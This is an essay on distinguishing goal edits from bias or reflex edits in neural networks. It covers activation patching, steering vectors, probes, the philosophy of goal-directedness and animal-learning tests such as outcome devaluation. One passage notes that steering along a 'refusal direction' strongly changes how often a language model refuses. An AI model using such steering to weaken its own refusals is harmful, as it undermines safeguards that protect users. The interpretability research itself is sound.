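# How to tell an edit to a goal from an edit to a bias or a reflex

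## Goals, biases and reflexes, and how they can be edited

A self-driving car that ends up somewhere new may have a new destination, or it may have a steering fault. The same question arises with artificial neural networks, because researchers can now alter a network's internal workings so that its behaviour shifts toward a new place, topic or answer. Neuroscientists can do something similar to an animal by stimulating its brain. In both cases, it is often impossible to tell from the new behaviour alone whether the intervention changed the system's goal or changed only its behaviour.

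Suppose a self-driving car travels every morning from its depot down Mill Street to the railway station. An engineer could change its destination to a bakery halfway down Mill Street, and the car would park there. She could instead keep the destination but set the wheels to pull right, and the car might drift against the kerb and happen to get stuck outside the bakery. Or she could make the brakes fire whenever the camera detects a red object, and the car would stop at the red letter box by the bakery door. The car ends up on Mill Street in all three cases, so a record of only the street where it stopped wouldn't show which edit she made.

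The differences show when the car starts from somewhere else, such as the far side of town. If its destination is the bakery, it takes turnings it has never needed before and still arrives. If its wheels pull right, it runs into a different kerb. If its brakes respond to red, it stops at the first red bus.

An outcome is a goal of a system when the system selects its actions as means to that outcome. A car heading to a bakery turns left at one junction and right at another because those turns lead there, and it would turn differently if different roads were open. Route-planning software that compares routes and picks one that reaches the destination has a goal in this sense, whether or not it is conscious.

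A bias, in the sense used here, is a constant push toward some actions, whatever they lead to. The car pulls to the right on every road, including roads where right is the wrong way. A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus, regardless of its results on that occasion. The car brakes at the letter box whether stopping prevents a collision or causes one. A habit also needs a trigger, but the system has learned it, usually because the response once had good results. The car would have a habit if its software had learned over several months to pull in at the bakery at eight o'clock because passengers rated those trips highly, and it kept pulling in after they had stopped wanting bread.

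After a goal edit, the system chooses actions because they help bring about a new outcome. A bias edit makes some actions or outputs more likely regardless of what they lead to. An edit can also install a reflex or a false belief. An example of a false belief is when someone changes the map so that the station appears at the bakery's address, and the car drives to Mill Street, still trying to reach the station. A single edit may well do more than one of these things.

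### Weights, activations and policies

A neural network has no labelled fields, unlike an ordinary navigation system, where an engineer who overwrites the field labelled "destination" knows what she has changed.

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each camera pixel. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on, usually after a simple further step such as turning a negative sum into zero. For example, a unit that receives 2 and 1 and has weights 3 and −4 computes (2 × 3) + (1 × −4) = 2. That 2 is an activation, a number the network computes while it processes a particular input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*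 (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) uses a language model that holds a list of 3,584 activations for each piece of text at each layer.

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare a model's weights to a landscape of possible behaviours and its activations to the path the model takes through it. Further training reshapes the landscape. A new prompt (the text a user gives a language model) moves the starting point. An edit to the activations deflects the path but doesn't change the landscape, so the effect ends when the researcher stops applying the edit.

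In a system that acts, the end result is a policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. At one junction, the car's policy might give 0.9 to driving straight on and 0.1 to turning right. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text.

A policy is only a list of probabilities, with no separate entry for goals, and every effective edit changes some of those probabilities. The kinds of edit differ in the pattern of these changes. A goal edit makes the car more likely to turn right at junctions where the bakery is to the right, and left where it is to the left. A bias edit makes a right turn more likely at both. A reflex edit changes the probabilities at either junction only when something red is in view. The three edits can have exactly the same effect at one junction, so watching the car there may not be enough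 to tell them apart.

### Four ways to edit a network

Activation patching needs two runs of the same network. The researcher records the activations from one run, starts a second run on a different input, overwrites some of the second run's activations with the recorded ones, and lets the rest of the calculation proceed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, define the effect of a patch as a difference between two scores:

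effect = M(unpatched run) − M(patched run)

Here M is any single number that captures the behaviour of interest, such as how far the network prefers one answer to another. It is often more useful to ask how much of the gap between the two runs the patch closed:

recovery = (M(patched) − M(recipient)) / (M(donor) − M(recipient))

If the recipient run scores 2, the donor run 10 and the patched run 8, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. A value near 1 means that the patch transferred nearly all of the difference in behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that recovery can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes unstable when the donor and recipient runs score almost the same.

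We could do this to the car by recording its activations on a trip to the bakery and writing them over the corresponding activations while it is heading for the station. If the car then pulls in at the bakery, the patch may have carried over a destination or, equally, the next movement of the steering wheel, since the recorded activations can hold both.

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the researcher adds to the activations. The commonest recipe is to collect activations from two sets of examples, average each set and subtract:

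v = (mean activation in examples with the behaviour) − (mean activation in examples without it)

While the network is running, each list of activations h at the chosen layer becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength of the edit. Barez and colleagues give refusal in language models as an example. The direction is the average of the activations on requests that the model refuses minus the average on requests that it should answer. Moving the activations along this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses.

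A steering vector adds the same push every time, but it can edit either a goal or a bias. Which one it edits depends only on how the network's later layers use the altered numbers. Suppose the network drives a car. If the later layers use those numbers as a destination, the addition sets a constant new destination, and the network will steer the car there from any starting point. If they use them as a turn of the wheel, the same addition pulls the car to the right.

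Edits along a probe's direction begin with a measurement. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some feature off a network's activations: whether the car is about to turn, say, or whether a sentence is positive. In its plainest form it multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds everything up and compares the total with a threshold. The learned numbers form a list w, which picks out a direction in the space of possible activations. Adding some multiple of w should make the feature more present, and the researcher can also remove it, by taking away the part of h that lies along w:

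h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment that added vectors to the activations of an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. The vectors came from probes and had 32 numbers each. In one set of hand-made levels, the boxes and their targets all lay in one region of the board, which the agent could reach by a short path or a long one. It normally took the short one. Adding the vectors changed the path it planned and followed, at every layer the researchers tried. The boxes still had to go to the same targets, so the change is most naturally read as a plan edit, which changes the route to an outcome but not the outcome.

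A probe by itself shows only that information is present in the network, so it is stronger evidence when combined with an edit. Barez and colleagues explain that the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the feature, or information that no later layer uses. Researchers can check the probe's reading by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and seeing how much better the real one does. They can check whether the network uses the feature by removing it and watching the behaviour. If the behaviour suffers, the information probably mattered, but no change is weaker evidence, because the network may have held a second copy.

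Transplanting weights is the most drastic of the four, since it alters the network itself and affects every later input. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) describes a way to do this in transformers, the networks behind current language models. The procedure takes a block of adjacent layers from the middle of a donor model, trains the block on its own, saves it, inserts it into a recipient model, and then trains again to restore the recipient's performance. The block could be inserted at a different depth from its original one, and early positions in the recipient worked best. The aim was to transfer general knowledge of language, which is different from transplanting a goal. Anyone who tried to transplant a goal this way would also have to show that the new behaviour came from the inserted layers, because the final round of training could also have produced it.

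### Control edits, and what a successful edit leaves open

Almost any large enough change to a network's activations will change its behavior, so researchers compare the real edit with a control edit that resembles it in every respect except the one they think matters. For a steering vector, the usual control is a vector of random numbers, rescaled to the same length as the real one (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). If the random vector works as well as the real one, the real vector's particular direction doesn't explain its effect.

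Shih and colleagues' experiments show both the value and the limits of such controls. They gave two language models worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer taught the task, and then added a steering vector meant to restore it. They scored each edit by how far it moved the model toward the right answer. A score of 1 meant the edit helped as much as patching in activations from an unshuffled run at the chosen layer and every later layer. In a Llama model translating English into Spanish, the task's own vector clearly outperformed the controls, scoring 0.82, while four other directions of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09.

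The other model, from the Qwen family, had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. Its task vector scored 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction and between 0.61 and 0.67 for three directions built from the model's own activations. One of those three belonged to a different task. A researcher who had run only the random control would have wrongly concluded that the vector was specific to its task, so a good experiment also includes directions with some structure.

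The Llama result shows that this direction matters and that others of equal size do not, but even this is not enough to distinguish a goal from a bias. A bias that pulls a car to the right would pass the same test, since few other adjustments of the same size would bring the car to the right-hand kerb.

The central difficulty is that researchers usually score an edit by whether behaviour changed as they intended, and every kind of edit in the car example can get a perfect score. Shih and colleagues point out that two computations can reach the same answer by different means. Similarly, Barez and colleagues say that a successful steering intervention is evidence that the altered activations influence the behaviour, but that it may have worked by changing several features at once or through an unexpected pathway.

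Put in terms of probability, an observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. The car's arrival in Mill Street is about equally likely whether it has a new destination, a pull in the wheels or jumpy brakes, so it hardly bears on the choice between them. Repeating the same trip a thousand times would not help. What helps is to put the edited system somewhere the explanations predict different behaviour, and researchers have proposed five main ways of doing that:

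- New routes: start the car from places it has never started from, and see whether it reaches the bakery by streets that the edit never involved.
- Obstacles: block the road in front of it, and see whether it goes round and picks up its course again on the other side.
- New contexts: give it a different kind of decision, such as where to book a parking space, and see whether the bakery governs that choice as well.
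- Loss of the outcome's value: make a visit to the bakery worthless without touching the drive there, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, and see whether the car stops going.
- A broken link between action and outcome: arrange things so that turning right no longer brings the car any closer to the bakery, and see whether it gives up turning right.

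## Persistence and plasticity as marks of a goal

Putting an obstacle between something and its apparent goal is an old test. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, the psychologist William James (1918) compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in a straight line when nothing is in the way. If someone covers the magnet with a card, the filings press against the card forever and never go around its edge. If someone builds a wall in front of Romeo, he soon climbs it or finds another way. The filings follow a fixed path, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what is in between, whereas Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path as much as he needs to.

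James's second comparison is a harder test. Air bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an upturned jar full of water, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog that needs to breathe also swims straight up, but when it meets the glass it explores until it gets down and out under the rim, even though this means moving away from the air at first. James took this choice of means to a future end as the mark of a mind, but the contrast between the bubbles and the frog is useful even to someone who thinks a mindless machine could do what the frog does.

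He also reported an experiment that makes the contrast less clear. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. James's second chapter describes the same behavior in a frog whose brain no longer connects with its spinal cord. The stump moves uselessly, many frogs pause "as if for deliberation", and then the other foot goes quickly to the spot. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, argued that this could not be mere machinery. If irritated skin set off the right leg as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun, they reasoned, losing the foot would leave the stump waving but would not make the left leg move.

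Pflüger and Lewes drew their inference too quickly, because two reflexes could produce the same behavior. One could move the near leg, and another could move the far leg if the skin stays irritated. The pair would look resourceful only because the second acts after the first has failed. James left open whether Pflüger and Lewes had reasoned well, and some of what he recorded suggests a mechanical response. Some frogs only wave the stump, and the wiping movements vary so little that he compared them to a jumping-jack's. A better experiment would block the second foot as well. A system with a short list of backup responses would then run out of them, whereas a system that chose its movements for their effect would try something else. A change of means is therefore weak evidence of a goal when that particular change could have been a backup response.

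### From feedback to plasticity and persistence

In the 1940s, researchers began to explain the pursuit of a fixed end in terms of feedback. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as action that narrows the gap between the current state of affairs and an intended one. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the system's remaining error. In this sense, a torpedo that steers by signals from its target has a purpose, but a clock doesn't, because it runs in an orderly way without moving toward any final condition. Feedback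 can also make a machine miss its goal. A machine that steers toward a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger correction, and overshoot further the other way.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also drew an early version of the distinction between editing a goal and editing a movement. A person who lifts a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscles follow without separate commands. An experimenter who stimulates the brain's motor cortex activates the pathways to the muscles but, in their words, "does not trip a purpose". In the self-driving car, this is the difference between entering a new destination and turning the wheel. They made this point to explain why physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary movement, but reported no experiment testing it.

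The next generation of accounts started from patterns of behaviour. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) recounts that Sommerhoff (1950) required a system to modify its behaviour with respect to its target, while Braithwaite (1953) singled out movement toward the goal under a variety of circumstances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel also required the parts of a goal-directed system to respond to changes in one another, so that when something disturbs one part, others compensate. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates this with the blood of mammals, which is about 90% water. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the concentration returns to its usual level. Nagel denied that control by an internal program was enough to make a system goal-directed. His counterexample,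 recounted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), was the knee jerk, which is under such control but doesn't persist toward anything.

Two properties recur in these accounts, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines both relative to a particular outcome:

- Plasticity: the system achieves the outcome from different starting positions, or by different causal routes.
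- Persistence: when disturbances within a certain range occur, the system compensates for them and so stays on a causal path to the outcome.

A disturbance here is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. These philosophers deliberately left the word "goal" out of both definitions because they hoped to explain what a goal is in terms of ordinary causes.

### Measuring the two properties

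Lee and McShea turned each property into a number. They measure persistence by how much more often than chance a system moves toward the goal:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the total number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move in the same surroundings would do so. A system that moves at random scores about 0, and one that never moves away from the goal scores 1. R is 0.5 in an open corridor, but walls change it. In some corners of a grid, every available move leads toward the goal, so R is 1 and P is undefined. The formula doesn't require a push, because a push only leaves the system at a new point, and P describes which way it tends to go from there.

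For plasticity, the researcher plots the length of the system's path against its starting distance from the goal, fits a straight line and takes the reciprocal of the slope S:

Q = 1/S

A system that always goes straight to its goal travels one extra metre for every extra metre between its starting point and the goal, so Q is 1. If it travels four extra metres instead, Q is 0.25. Tugby's definition concerns whether a system reaches its goal from different starting points, while Lee and McShea measure how efficiently it gets there. They measure efficiency rather than arrival because, on a line or a flat surface, even a random walk eventually reaches the goal unless something keeps it away.

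They first tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, along which the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily. A bacterium swims in straight runs, tumbling into a random new direction between them, and its runs are longer when the concentration is increasing. In one band of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 half-second moves went up the gradient, or 52.3%, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel. Plasticity was 0.714 for one finishing line and 0.502 for another further up the gradient.

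The second subject was a person who searched 40 times for a heat source hidden under a metal plate, moving one finger along the lines of a 17-by-9 grid. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 grid units and was higher within about four units of the source, where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of distance added nearly six steps to the search.

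The bacteria thus combined low persistence with high plasticity, and the person did the reverse. Lee and McShea conclude that the two properties are partly independent, and that goal-directedness has several components and comes in degrees. In their thought experiment, one person has high persistence and low plasticity: he zigzags so finely that almost every step brings him slightly closer to his goal. Another, who has low persistence and high plasticity, wanders aimlessly most of the time and occasionally dashes straight at hers.

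The thought experiment is the better argument. The bacterial plasticity scores include only tracks that reached the finishing line during filming, which favours short tracks, although Lee and McShea doubt that this distorted the slope much. The person's score compares straight-line distance with steps along a grid, so even a perfect search for a diagonal target would score below 1. Lee and McShea give little weight to the contrast between the species because the two tasks were very different.

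They also warn that the numbers can't show whether a system has a goal, because the researcher has to say where the goal is before counting moves toward it.

### Marbles, thermostats and missiles

Few people would say that a marble has the goal of reaching the bottom of a bowl, or that a pendulum has the goal of hanging still, yet both are persistent and plastic. If we flick the marble up the side, it rolls back, and if we release it anywhere on the slope, it comes to rest at the bottom. The pendulum also returns to rest after a gust of wind.

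A thermostat that controls both heating and cooling also passes. The house returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, and it gets there from a cold start or a hot one. But if someone turns the dial to 16, the same machinery holds the house at 16, whereas we would have to tilt or reshape the bowl to give the marble a new resting place.

A homing missile also passes, since it turns back toward its target after a deflection and can reach it from the south or the west. It follows the target if the target moves, so it isn't simply pulled in one fixed direction. But a missile that steered only by its target's bearing would fly into a hill in its way, much as James's filings press against the card. A system can be persistent and plastic in open space and still be unable to make a detour.

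Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent of one another. Bedau examines several versions of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each:

- The system has at least two independent variables. So does a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature of the air.
- It has at least two independent forces that restore it to its goal. So does a pendulum with a steel bob that swings above a magnet.
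- Those forces are coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood.
- The system's own structure, and not only the laws of nature, makes the corrections match the disturbances. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, which holds a steam engine's speed steady only while it is attached to the engine. But a marble stops returning to the same place if someone shatters the bowl, so it passes too.

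Extra complexity doesn't give a system a goal either. Bedau's example is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band whose temperature depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

In Bedau's view, a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl has no goal because its return does nobody any good. If the marble and bowl were an animal's organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but its rolling would serve a goal. This may have merits as a definition, but we can't use it to tell an edit to a goal from an edit to a bias. A car that pulls to the right has a bias even if the pull happens to leave passengers somewhere useful, and an engineer can give a car a goal, such as a destination, that is of no use to anyone.

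On Barandiaran and Rama's account in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, a system starts an action in relation to a goal and compensates for disturbances or changes strategy along the way. At the end it registers success and moves on, keeps trying, or gives up in a way that makes sense given its other goals. Their theory concerns living things, but how an action ends can be informative about a machine too. For example, a car whose destination is the bakery parks when it arrives, while a car that has drifted against the kerb outside may still be turning its wheels.

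### Goals that the system never reaches

The criterion also appears to leave out systems that do have goals. People have searched for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail, but nobody has found either one from any starting point. As the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959, an object that doesn't exist sends no signals to correct a searcher's course. This is a serious problem for the claim that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback from its goal.

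Tugby discusses another of Scheffler's examples, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole but nothing comes out. The cat never catches anything, so its behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse and various other goals about equally well. The natural reply is to ask what the cat would have done in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it and adjusted its chase as the mouse dodged.

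This reply helps, but Tugby shows that the resulting definition still has counterexamples. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, the owner would put down some salmon and the cat would go for that instead. The cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that doesn't mean it is waiting for cream. A bird of prey that always misjudges its strike may reliably wound its prey even though its goal is to kill. We could add that the outcome must follow "unless something interferes", but if interference means whatever prevents the outcome, the condition is true of everything. Tugby suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that explains such facts about what a system would do, and that no list of those facts can replace it.

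These objections matter much less when testing an edit, because the tests only have to provide evidence. A researcher can run the same edited network thousands of times, supplying the mouse with and without the salmon. The bird of prey is still a useful warning that the outcome a system reliably produces may be its best attempt at a different outcome, and that a clumsy system can fail to reach a goal it has.

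### What an edit would have to do

If an edit is meant to change the car's goal from the station to the bakery, the car has to reach the bakery from new starting points and head for it again after being pushed off course. If it heads for the station after every push, it still has its old goal, and the edit may have changed only its route.

The researcher should compare the edited car with the unedited car under the same pushes and from the same starting points, since the unedited car will sometimes pass the bakery anyway. One way is to adapt Lee and McShea's formula, replacing R with the unedited car's share of moves toward the bakery. If 40% of the unedited car's moves brought it closer to the bakery, and the edit raised this to 85%, the result would be (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75. The researcher should choose pushes and starting points that put the station and the bakery in different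 directions. Otherwise a move toward one is also a move toward the other, and the researcher can't tell from the result which one the car is heading for.

An edit could meet both requirements and still be only a bias. Suppose an edit was meant to make the north-east corner of a large square grid a robot's goal, but it only fixed the probabilities of the robot's steps. Wherever it is, the robot steps north or east with probability 0.4 each and south or west with probability 0.1 each, and it stays put if a wall blocks the step. These probabilities don't depend on where the corner is or on what a step leads to.

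If we carry the robot ten squares south-west, it drifts back, and on an open grid it ends up in or near the corner from every starting point. In the middle of the grid, 80% of its steps reduce the number of squares between it and the corner, compared with 50% for a random walker, so its persistence is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. It gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 squares per step on average, so each extra square of distance takes about 1.67 steps. Its plasticity is therefore also about 0.6, or somewhat less if it has to travel far along a wall. The person who searched for the heat source scored lower on both measures.

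The drift is hard to tell from a goal partly because the target is in a corner. No square lies beyond the corner, so the drift points the right way from every square on an open grid. If the target were in the middle of the grid, a robot that started to the north-east of it would move away, which would quickly expose the drift. To tell the drift from a goal, we need a layout in which the robot has to move away from the corner before it can get closer.

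Suppose we build an L-shaped wall that blocks the robot's way north with one arm and its way east with the other, each ten squares long. The robot drifts into the angle between the arms, and to get out it has to go back ten squares. It steps toward each arm four times as often as away from it, so over a long run each square further back is a quarter as likely as the one before. The robot will therefore be ten squares back about a million times less often than it is against the wall (4^10 = 1,048,576). A robot that had the corner as its goal, and could plan that far ahead, would walk out. The detour has to be long because the drifting robot would soon get around an obstacle by chance if that took only one step back.

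If the robot gets stuck, it may still have the goal of reaching the corner but be planning badly. However, if the unedited robot could escape similar traps to reach its original target, and the edited robot can't escape them to reach the corner, the edit more likely produced a drift than a goal.

Escape doesn't prove the robot has the goal either. Suppose the robot had the same drift and one more rule, to turn left at any obstacle and follow it until the way was clear. It could escape many traps of this kind and carry on to the corner, but it would follow a wall in the same way even if the wall led nowhere near the corner.

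## Sensitivity to what an action brings about

A robot that drifts north-east and follows walls will reach its corner from most starting points, and it will keep going there even when the corner is no longer worth reaching. Psychologists who study animal learning can detect this kind of behaviour by changing the outcome's value or its link to the action. They developed these tests to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food or only because pressing in that place has become automatic.

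Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate a position they took in 1990. We should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires, they argue, only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief about what it leads to and a desire for that result. *Actions and Habits* (2018) sets out how to test for each:

- Desire criterion: the action depends on the present value of its outcome. If the outcome becomes worth less to the animal, the animal performs the action less.
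- Belief criterion: the action depends on its link to the outcome. If lowering the outcome's value reduces the action, it does so because the animal has learned that this action produces that outcome.

A response can meet the desire criterion without being aimed at anything. A dog that salivates at a bell announcing food may salivate less once the food has made it ill, but it never salivated to get the food. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that these reflexes, called Pavlovian, often weaken when the outcome loses value but don't respond to changes in what the response brings about, so they call an action goal-directed only if it is sensitive to both kinds of change.

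### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whatever they did. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the earned food and the other half an aversion to the free food, using injections of lithium chloride after eating to make the rats ill. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever and counted presses in extinction, meaning that no food of either type arrived. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

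The second food is a control, because illness might make a rat press less for reasons unrelated to what pressing earns. Both groups became ill and both learned to dislike a food, so a general loss of appetite would have affected them equally. In one of the two experiments, the foods alternated strictly within each session, so the rats had met both on the same occasions. The foods differed in that only one of them depended on the lever.

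The devaluation has to happen away from the lever. If a rat pressed, ate and then felt ill, the illness might directly weaken the habit of pressing, much as a punishment would, and the rat could stop without knowing what pressing produced. The test withholds food for the same reason. A rat that pressed and received a pellet it now found disgusting would soon stop, even if it had been pressing out of habit. Without pellets, it can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

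Adams and Dickinson also had to show that the two aversions were equally strong, because a weak aversion to the free food would have produced the same difference between the groups. They later let the rats earn food again, and these tests confirmed that the aversions were comparable.

A later experiment shows how easily devaluation can mislead. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and pull a chain, in a set order, to get a drink. Half pressed first and half pulled first. After 15 sessions with water, the rats had one session with sugar solution. Eight were made ill with lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The two groups had behaved almost identically in the sugar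 session. The immediate group performed the first action 5.8 times a minute and the second 6.9 times, compared with 5.5 and 6.5 in the delayed group.

The next day, with no sugar available, the immediate group performed the final action less than the delayed group did, but the groups didn't differ on the first action. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again between the illness and the test did perform the first action less, which suggests that it hadn't become a habit. Apparently a rat has to taste the food after its illness, and find it unpleasant, before the new value affects an action that is several steps from eating. Rescorla found in the 1990s that devaluation could work without this extra taste. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats didn't have to push open a panel to reach the food, so pressing the lever came immediately before eating.

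Balleine and colleagues attribute the decline in the final action to a Pavlovian process. In their view, the action nearest the food becomes less attractive when the food does, whether or not the animal is using the action as a means. If they are right, the final action passed the test for a reason that doesn't require a goal, and the other action failed even though it was goal-directed.

### Contingency degradation

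To test the belief criterion, researchers leave the food as attractive as ever and break its connection with the action. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes the standard method, contingency degradation, in terms of two probabilities: the chance of food if the animal acts and the chance of food if it doesn't. The difference between them measures how much the action contributes:

link = p(food | press) − p(food | no press)

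Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses and no chance otherwise, so the link is 0.05. The experimenter then starts delivering free pellets in the seconds without a press and raises their probability to 5%, which reduces the link to zero. The design keeps the chance of food after a press the same, so a process that merely strengthens whatever comes before food would still strengthen pressing. A rat that presses in order to get food, however, no longer has a reason to press.

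Free food also fills the rat up and takes time to eat, and either effect could reduce pressing. Researchers therefore train two actions with two different foods and give only one of the foods for free. Balleine reports that breaking the link between one action and its food doesn't affect an action that earns a different food, so general fullness can't be the explanation. The rat might still have had enough of the free food in particular. A parallel result in people makes that less likely to be the full explanation, because they also judge that the action does less to cause the outcome when the link weakens.

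If the experimenter raises the free food above 5%, the link becomes negative and the rat gets less food by pressing than by not pressing. Psychologists call this an omission schedule, and an animal that acts to get the outcome should stop even faster.

Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon whose pecking was not sensitive to what it brought about. A small light had reliably signalled food, and the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then made every peck at the light cancel the food. Food stopped following the light, and after a while the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and such cycles can continue indefinitely.

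The critics Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal on an omission schedule might reasonably keep believing that its approach produces food, because it still gets food some of the time. The cycles count against this, because the pigeon resumed pecking after a run of trials in which it had received food without pecking. Those trials were evidence that it didn't need to peck, but they restored the connection between the light and food, which is what would matter to a bird that pecks at signals of food.

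### Turning an action into a habit

Whether a rat's action passes these tests can depend on how much training the rat has had. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) summarises the usual finding from the work of Dickinson and others. After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food than for one they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued food, provided they receive none of it during the test.

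Habits may come from losing track of what an action brings about, rather than from repetition itself. In 1985 Dickinson argued that an overtrained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences any relation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. He supported this with evidence that rats also form habits after little training if the experimenter keeps that relation weak. One way is to reward the first press after a certain interval, since pressing faster then earns hardly any more food. If the experimenter rewards every tenth press instead, twice as many presses earn twice as much. *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (Rescorla and Colwill, 1985) shows that overtraining doesn't always produce a habit. *Actions and Habits* offers a model in which the effect of devaluation depends on the reward schedule, the amount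 of training and whether the animal has a choice of actions.

Researchers have found it difficult to produce habits in people through repetition. De Wit and colleagues could find only one experiment that had done it, by Tricomi and colleagues (2009). That experiment taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack than people who had trained for one.

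De Wit and colleagues then made five attempts of their own, using at least 24 people per group. In one, 74 students avoided electric shocks to either wrist by pressing the pedal on the side where a signal appeared on a screen. A group of 36 practised twice with each signal, and a group of 38 practised 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the students it would get no more shocks. Students who had formed a habit would have kept pressing the pedal on that side. Longer training didn't make this more likely, and it made no difference in a version with loud noises, in a game with rewards, or in two attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment.

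The pedal experiment involved only thirty-three repetitions in one sitting, far fewer than the number of times someone has locked their front door, so we can learn little from it about everyday habits. The two failed replications are more troubling because they used the task that had worked before. De Wit and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind may not detect the effects of practice in people. In edited networks, too, we can't assume that a response is a habit just because the network has produced it many times, or that it isn't one just because training was short.

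### A cue that favours one action

Suppose a rat has learned that one lever earns pellets and another earns sugar solution, and has learned separately that a clicking sound means pellets are coming. If an experimenter plays the clicks while both levers are available, the rat will press the pellet lever more, even though the clicks have never accompanied lever pressing and pressing currently earns nothing. Psychologists call this Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, because learning about a signal transfers to an action. *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* (Campese and Laurent, 2023) distinguishes this specific form, in which the cue favours actions that earn the same outcome, from a general form, in which a cue for something pleasant invigorates all sorts of actions that earn pleasant things.

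The specific form is the closest thing in animal psychology to a bias edit. The experimenter plays a sound, and the rat's choices shift toward one outcome, though that outcome is no more valuable and the lever no more effective than before. If the sound only biases the rat's choices, the shift should persist when the outcome loses its value.

Seabrooke, Le Pelley and colleagues (2017) tested this with crisps and popcorn in *Evidence of a goal-directed process in human Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*. Sixty participants learned which of two keys earned points for each snack. The experimenters then brushed one of the snacks with a paste of olive oil and ground cloves and had everyone taste it. Participants rated it about five points below the other snack on a seven-point scale. On each test trial, they saw a picture of crisps, a picture of popcorn or a grey rectangle, and then chose a key.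 They didn't learn what they had won, but the experimenters told them they would have to eat it all at the end.

After excluding ten people who had got the keys or pictures wrong, Seabrooke and colleagues found that participants mostly chose the key for the untainted snack, so their choices did take value into account. Showing a picture of the untainted snack instead of the grey rectangle also raised choice of that snack's key by about 19 percentage points, and showing the tainted snack raised choice of its key by about 13. The difference of 6 points was not statistically significant, and by their analysis the data were about five times more likely if the two effects were equal than if they differed. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −10 to 22 points, so devaluation could have weakened the cue's effect considerably without this experiment detecting it.

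One common explanation is that the picture brings the snack to mind, and thinking of the snack prompts the animal to press the key that earned it, without checking whether the snack is worth having. *Motivational sensitivity of outcome-response priming* describes theories that include this route from the thought of an outcome to an action. Some of these theories add a second route, in which the animal considers an action and then evaluates its result.

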